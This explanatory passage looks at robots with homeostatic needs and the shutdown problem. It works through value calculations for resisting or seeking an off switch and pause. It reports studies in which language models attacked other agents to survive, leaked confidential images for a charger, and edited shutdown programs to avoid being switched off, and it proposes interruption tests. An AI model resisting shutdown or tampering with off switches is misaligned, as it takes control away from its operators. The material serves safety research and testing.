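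In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a critical review of such arguments, Thorstad (2026) objects that they need further assumptions. Staying on may help with one of an agent's goals but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. Without knowing all the goals and their weights, nobody can conclude that the agent will try to stay on. Thorstad asks whether AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity, but the objection is just as useful for a parcel robot, because its designer has written down the goals and weights and can calculate whether resisting shutdown would serve them overall.

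### What being switched off is worth

Suppose a robot has a discount factor γ of 0.99 and expects an average drive of 0.2 for the rest of its life. The program codes switching it off as termination with no further reward, so being switched off is worth 0. Because a reward of x at every step adds up to x ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 100x, continuing is worth 100 if the robot earns 1 point per step alive, and −20 if it loses points equal to its drive. Under drive reduction, the identity derived earlier gives:

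current drive − 0.01 × (0.2 × 100) = current drive − 0.2

| Objective | Value of continuing | Value of being switched off | What scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per step alive | 100 | 0 | Staying on |
| Penalty on the level of drive | −20 | 0 | Being switched off |
| Drive reduction, starting at the set point | −0.2 | 0 | Being switched off |
| Drive reduction, starting at a drive of 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | Staying on |

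A robot with a survival reward always has a reason to resist being switched off, while one with a level penalty has a reason to press the off switch itself. Under drive reduction, staying on scores higher whenever the robot's current drive is above the expected future drive of 0.2, because it can still earn reward by recharging. A low-battery robot heading to the charger may therefore avoid an operator it would ignore after recharging, and a designer who tests only fully charged robots would miss this.

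A reward for work can easily outweigh the need. If the robot also earns 1 point per parcel and delivers one every 50 steps, continuing is worth 2 points more. Even at its set point, it then has 1.8 points to lose by stopping. This incentive comes entirely from the parcels, so a robot without any needs would have it too.

The treatment of death also affects the robot's incentive to resist being switched off. If the program treats the off switch as death and assigns death a high drive, such as 1, to discourage self-destruction, being switched off at the set point is worth −1. The robot then gains 0.8 by resisting, whatever its level of need. The simulator should therefore distinguish being switched off by an operator from a fatal breakdown.

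Thorstad describes a more general result by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024). In Thornley's model, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. If the agent's preferences meet six conditions, it will reliably prevent the press when it prefers the outcome without one, and reliably cause the press when it prefers the outcome with one. One condition is that the agent cares only about the consequences, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

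A designer can break that condition with a large enough penalty for tampering. Suppose blocking the button lowers the chance of a press from 50 to 10 per cent. Blocking is then worth 40 points to the robot with the survival reward, but only 0.16 points to the robot with drive reduction when its drive is 0.6. A penalty of 1 point would deter the second robot but not the first.

Rewarding the robot for being switched off is harder to get right. The robot still resists if the bonus is too small, and provokes the operator into pressing the button if it is too large. Under drive reduction, no fixed bonus works at every level of need. A bonus of 0.4 makes the robot neutral at a drive of 0.6, but when the robot is at its set point, it gains 0.6 points by provoking a press.

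The designer can avoid both problems by treating the off switch like a time limit, so that the learning target still includes the estimated future reward. Being switched off then neither raises nor lowers the robot's expected reward, whatever its current need. Because the robot is indifferent to the switch, it has no reason to repair a broken one or to stay within the operator's reach. An inaccurate value estimate can also bring back the incentive to seek or avoid being switched off.

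### When the robot is only paused

Operators pause robots much more often than they retire them, and the battery keeps draining during a pause. Suppose a pause lasts 100 steps, the drive rises steadily from 0 to 1 during it, and the robot then quickly returns to its usual average of 0.2. The pause lowers the robot's total reward from −0.20 to −0.34 under drive reduction, and from −20 to −34 under a level penalty. With either objective, the robot scores highest if someone switches it off for good, lower if nobody interrupts it, and lowest if someone pauses it. An agent that passes a test with a permanent off switch can therefore still resist a pause.

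A needy robot loses more from pauses. Starting from a drive of 0.6, a 40-step pause at the same rate of drain lowers the total from 0.40 to 0.20. The robot with a survival reward loses nothing from the pause itself if paused steps count as steps alive. But if one in ten 100-step pauses ends with the drained battery killing it, it loses an average of almost 4 points per pause.

These figures also depend on whether the agent's clock runs during the pause. If the program skips the pause and counts it as a single step, the rise in drive from 0 to 1 lowers the total only from −0.20 to about −0.21. Many real controllers stop running while the robot is paused, so a simulator that counts every paused step could train the robot to resist pauses more strongly.

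Plugging the robot in during a pause keeps the pause from draining its battery, but if the robot resumes with more charge than it had before, it can learn to seek interruptions. It can also learn this if the reward ignores the drain during the pause but counts the recharge afterwards. A cleaner method is to end the episode when the pause begins, as at a time limit, and start a new one when the robot resumes.

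### Bounded goals in small worlds

Pihlakas built nine grid-world benchmarks to test whether agents can handle bounded goals. The inner map measures five squares by five, and an episode lasts 400 steps. In the simplest benchmark, the agent scores by eating, with no upper limit. Others subtract points for too little or too much food, add a need for water, or add gold that the agent can collect without limit. One contains food that regrows more slowly when little of it is left, and another has two agents share a single food tile.

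Pihlakas trained agents with three standard learning methods, each using three kinds of network. Each combination had 100 separate training runs of about a million steps, with 100 test episodes after each run. Pihlakas also tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, which learned only from the messages of one practice episode and then had one test episode. The table gives average scores when the map changed between episodes.

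| Benchmark | Random moves | Best trained agent | gpt-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food without a limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food within a range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and water within a range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Food and water within a range, plus gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |
| Food that regrows | 9.04 | 4.67 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
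| One food tile for two agents | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

The best agents performed almost perfectly when more food was always better, but did about as badly as random movement when they had to keep food within a range. The hand-written rules show that the task is possible. Keeping the map the same throughout improved the best score on the range task only to −72.91. Giving an agent a bounded objective therefore does not guarantee that it will learn to stay within the bounds.

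Each score combines penalties for consuming too little and too much, so an agent that starves can score as badly as one that overeats, and the scores don't show that the agents were greedy. The language model's score for two needs is exactly twice its score for one. That would be an odd coincidence if it ate constantly and never drank, so it may have done neither. Publishing the two penalties separately would show whether the agents consumed too little or too much.

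Training length may explain part of the failure. The simulated animals in Yoshida and colleagues' nutrition study trained for 150 million steps and learned to keep two nutrients near their set points. The two tasks differ in many other ways, but the study shows that agents can learn bounded objectives.

When food regrew, the agents that moved at random scored best because they found the food slowly, which gave it time to spread. The hand-written rules scored lowest because they included nothing about letting food recover. An agent can therefore use up a resource just by being good at finding it.

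These benchmarks don't yet test the central claim about control. Pihlakas suggests that learning to avoid harm would make agents easier to interrupt, but lists interruption among the themes for future benchmarks.

### Language models that read about energy

A language model can run a simulated agent if a program describes each situation to it in words and carries out its replies. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, did this with eight models in a 30-by-30 grid world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents that gather food. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gained 50 when it reached an energy source, and died when its energy ran out. The instructions listed these rules and the possible actions, including sharing energy and killing another agent to take its energy, but gave no goal.

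In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3 per cent of trials.

When an added sentence told the model that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. The energy rules were the same, so they can't explain the change. Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's drop as a sign of a genuine survival instinct outside the game. The drop is equally consistent with a model that continues whatever kind of story the instructions suggest.

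The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition, and the published averages and spreads also fit that number. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a drop at least this large would occur about 4 per cent of the time.

In another test the agents had to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models complied every time. When it led through poison, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in only 33.3 per cent of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied in all of them. The agents had been told that stepping on the poison would make them "die soon". The models that always complied probably died before reaching the treasure, since they advanced about 6.7 squares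 on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route. The refusals therefore don't necessarily show that a model put survival ahead of the task, because an agent that entered the poison might not have lived long enough to finish it.

Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to the models' training text, since people who write about decisions and scarce resources often reason about survival. If they are right, the results are weak evidence about agents trained with needs, because no model in the study was rewarded for energy or learned from running out of it. The results still matter to anyone who uses a language model to control a robot, because a battery reading in the instructions may lead the model to reproduce habits from human writing that the designer did not intend.

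### Robots run by language models

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a wheeled robot in an office. Most of their tests concerned household errands, but they also let the robot's battery run low and led the model to believe that its charger was broken. They then offered to fix the charger if the robot sent a picture of a laptop displaying a confidential document. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture. GPT-5 refused but gave the laptop's exact location.

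This is a real example of the stranger with a charger, but it doesn't show that low charge had any effect. Sharrock and colleagues report single conversations and no comparison with a full battery. They also suggest that Claude may not have understood that the information was confidential. Repeating the same request many times at full and at low charge would separate the effect of the need from poor judgement about confidential information.

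An accident during development prompted the test. When the robot's battery was running down and the dock had failed, the older model Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote pages of dramatic text about its failed attempts to dock. Newer models didn't do this, and Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failure. The episode is better evidence that a model's writing can go wrong after repeated errors than that a need can control a robot's behaviour.

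Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a more direct test of interruption. A language model controlled a robot dog with orders to patrol a room containing a large red button labelled as the dog's shutdown button. In 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, the model saw a person press the button and then acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the program that would carry it out. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made this resistance rarer but didn't eliminate it in simulation.

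With only ten physical trials, the true rate could be from about 7 to 65 per cent. The robot dog also had an unfinished patrol, and the test did not involve its battery. The result shows that a language model can interfere with a robot's off switch, but a bodily need was not the reason.

### Survival or an unfinished task

Palisade had first seen this behaviour in a test without a robot, where a model solves a series of maths problems and learns partway through that asking for the next one will shut it down. Schlatter et al. (2026) report in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to. The wording and position of the instruction greatly affected how often models interfered. They were less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt (the developer's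 standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message.

According to Thorstad's account of the study, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials at first. A request in the user's message to allow shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the request took priority over everything else lowered its rate to 2 per cent.

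Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes the resistance to conflicting instructions. A team there ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeating each version of the test 1,000 times, and counted the model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem and so triggered the shutdown. It complied 7 per cent of the time without a warning, and 84 per cent when it was told beforehand to allow a shutdown. It complied every time when the team also explained how to comply and made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the maths. It still complied every time when the team added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model.

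The same clear instructions also ended resistance in o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini, over 500 trials. When the request to shut down came only after the model had handed in its answers, all three models always complied, even without the clearer instructions. This matches the off-switch calculation, where most of the parcel robot's reason to resist came from its undelivered parcels.

A reply to the team's post disputes the conclusion, arguing that a model which resists shutdown to finish its task is following the reasoning that worries Omohundro and others. On this view, explicit instructions currently outweigh that reasoning but don't remove it. One of the researchers answered that a conflict with a specific task is enough to explain the results, and that they are not evidence of a general drive to survive. Both could be right, since neither explanation requires such a drive. For someone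 building a robot, the sensitivity to wording matters more than this disagreement, because nobody can write instructions for every situation the robot will meet.

Thorstad adds that one kind of task can't support broad conclusions, and that nothing harmful would have happened if the models had stayed on. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

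### Interruption

A useful interruption test has to give the agent some way to resist, such as driving out of the operator's reach. Otherwise, a pass shows only that the switch works. Since the incentive to resist can change with the agent's condition, the designer should run the test at, for example, 90, 50 and 10 per cent charge, with and without unfinished work. Each agent should face both a permanent shutdown and a pause.

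A robot can resist being switched off before anyone touches the switch, by staying away from it. To test for this, a person can carry a working remote switch in some trials and a dummy in others, coloured differently so the robot can tell them apart. If the robot keeps further away from the working switch, it has learned to avoid interruption, even if it always stops when the person presses the button. An agent trained without the need should take the same test, because it may avoid the switch just as much to continue its task.

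Repeating the test on one trained agent isn't enough, because the same learning method can produce both good and bad agents. Pihlakas trained a new agent in each run and saw one method do notably well in 95 per cent of runs and fail badly in the other 5 per cent. At that failure rate, five trained agents would all pass about 77 per cent of the time. A designer would need to train 59 agents to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad one.

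### Excess acquisition

To test whether an agent stops when it has enough, the designer can offer far more of a resource than the agent needs and record how much it takes after it reaches its set point. The test environment should include storage outside the agent's body, such as a shelf for spare batteries, because the set point doesn't limit what the agent keeps there.

Some stockpiling is sensible, as it was for the agents in *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* when resources were sparse. A designer can calculate a reasonable reserve, as in the example of the spare batteries, and count only what the agent takes beyond it. Making the supply more reliable should shrink the stockpile. If it doesn't, the agent may be collecting out of habit, or it may not have learned that the supply has improved.

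The test should also cover several set points, because the same study found that changing the set point can cause sudden switches between different behaviours in the same environment. If an operator lowers a robot's target from 80 to 75 per cent, the robot might therefore switch to a different behaviour instead of just charging for slightly less time. A test at 80 per cent alone would not reveal this.

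### Commands under need

A robot that obeys an order at 90 per cent charge may not obey it at 10 per cent. Suppose a robot is about to recharge when an operator orders it to clear a corridor, which takes 60 steps. With γ at 0.99, the delay reduces the value of the recharge by about 45 per cent. If the recharge would remove all of the robot's drive, this is a loss of 0.27 points when the drive is 0.6 and 0.045 points when it is 0.1. A robot that receives an immediate 0.1 points for starting to obey, and completes what it starts, will therefore clear the corridor when its drive is 0.1 but continue to the charger when its drive is 0.6.

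The designer should give the same command at many levels of charge, temperature and wear, and record how long the robot takes to start and whether it finishes. Some commands should interrupt a recharge. If compliance falls steadily as the need grows, the reward for obeying is probably too small compared with the drive. If it falls suddenly at a fixed level of charge, a safety filter that protects the reserve may be overriding the command.

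Some refusals are correct, because a robot with 2 per cent charge can't finish a task that needs 5 per cent. The test should count these refusals separately and check that the robot reports the problem instead of silently driving away. It should also include commands from people with no authority over the robot, some of whom offer to charge it. The robot fails if it obeys these people when its battery is low, even if it refuses them at other times and obeys its owner at every level of charge.

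### Harm to others' resources

An agent that regulates only its own body has no direct reason to leave anything for others. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested this with two simulated agents, of which only one had access to food. At each step that agent could eat or pass food to its partner. With a reward for its own drive alone, it rarely passed any, and letting it observe the partner's hunger made no difference. It learned to share only when its drive included the partner's:

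drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

The same pattern appeared in two larger worlds where agents had to move to fetch food. In the first world, an agent with the combined drive passed food too often if it couldn't observe its partner's hunger. If it could, it passed food mainly when the partner needed it.

The agents kept their food even though an episode in the first world ended if either of them went hungry for 10 steps. An agent that let its partner starve therefore cut its own life short. A survival reward would have given that agent a selfish reason to share, but under drive reduction an agent at its set point loses nothing when the episode ends. The objective that makes an agent easier to switch off can also make it neglect a partner it depends on.

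The simplest test for robots is to have two share one charger. The designer records how much working time the second robot loses when the first is the trained agent, and compares this with its loss when the first follows a simple rule, such as leaving at 80 per cent charge if another robot is waiting. The comparison is necessary because any robot that uses the charger takes some time from the other. A harder version includes parts that other machines are still using, and checks whether a worn robot takes them as spares. Both versions should include trials in which the second robot's battery is almost empty, because an agent that shares only when no robot loses anything by it hasn't learned to take the other's need into account.
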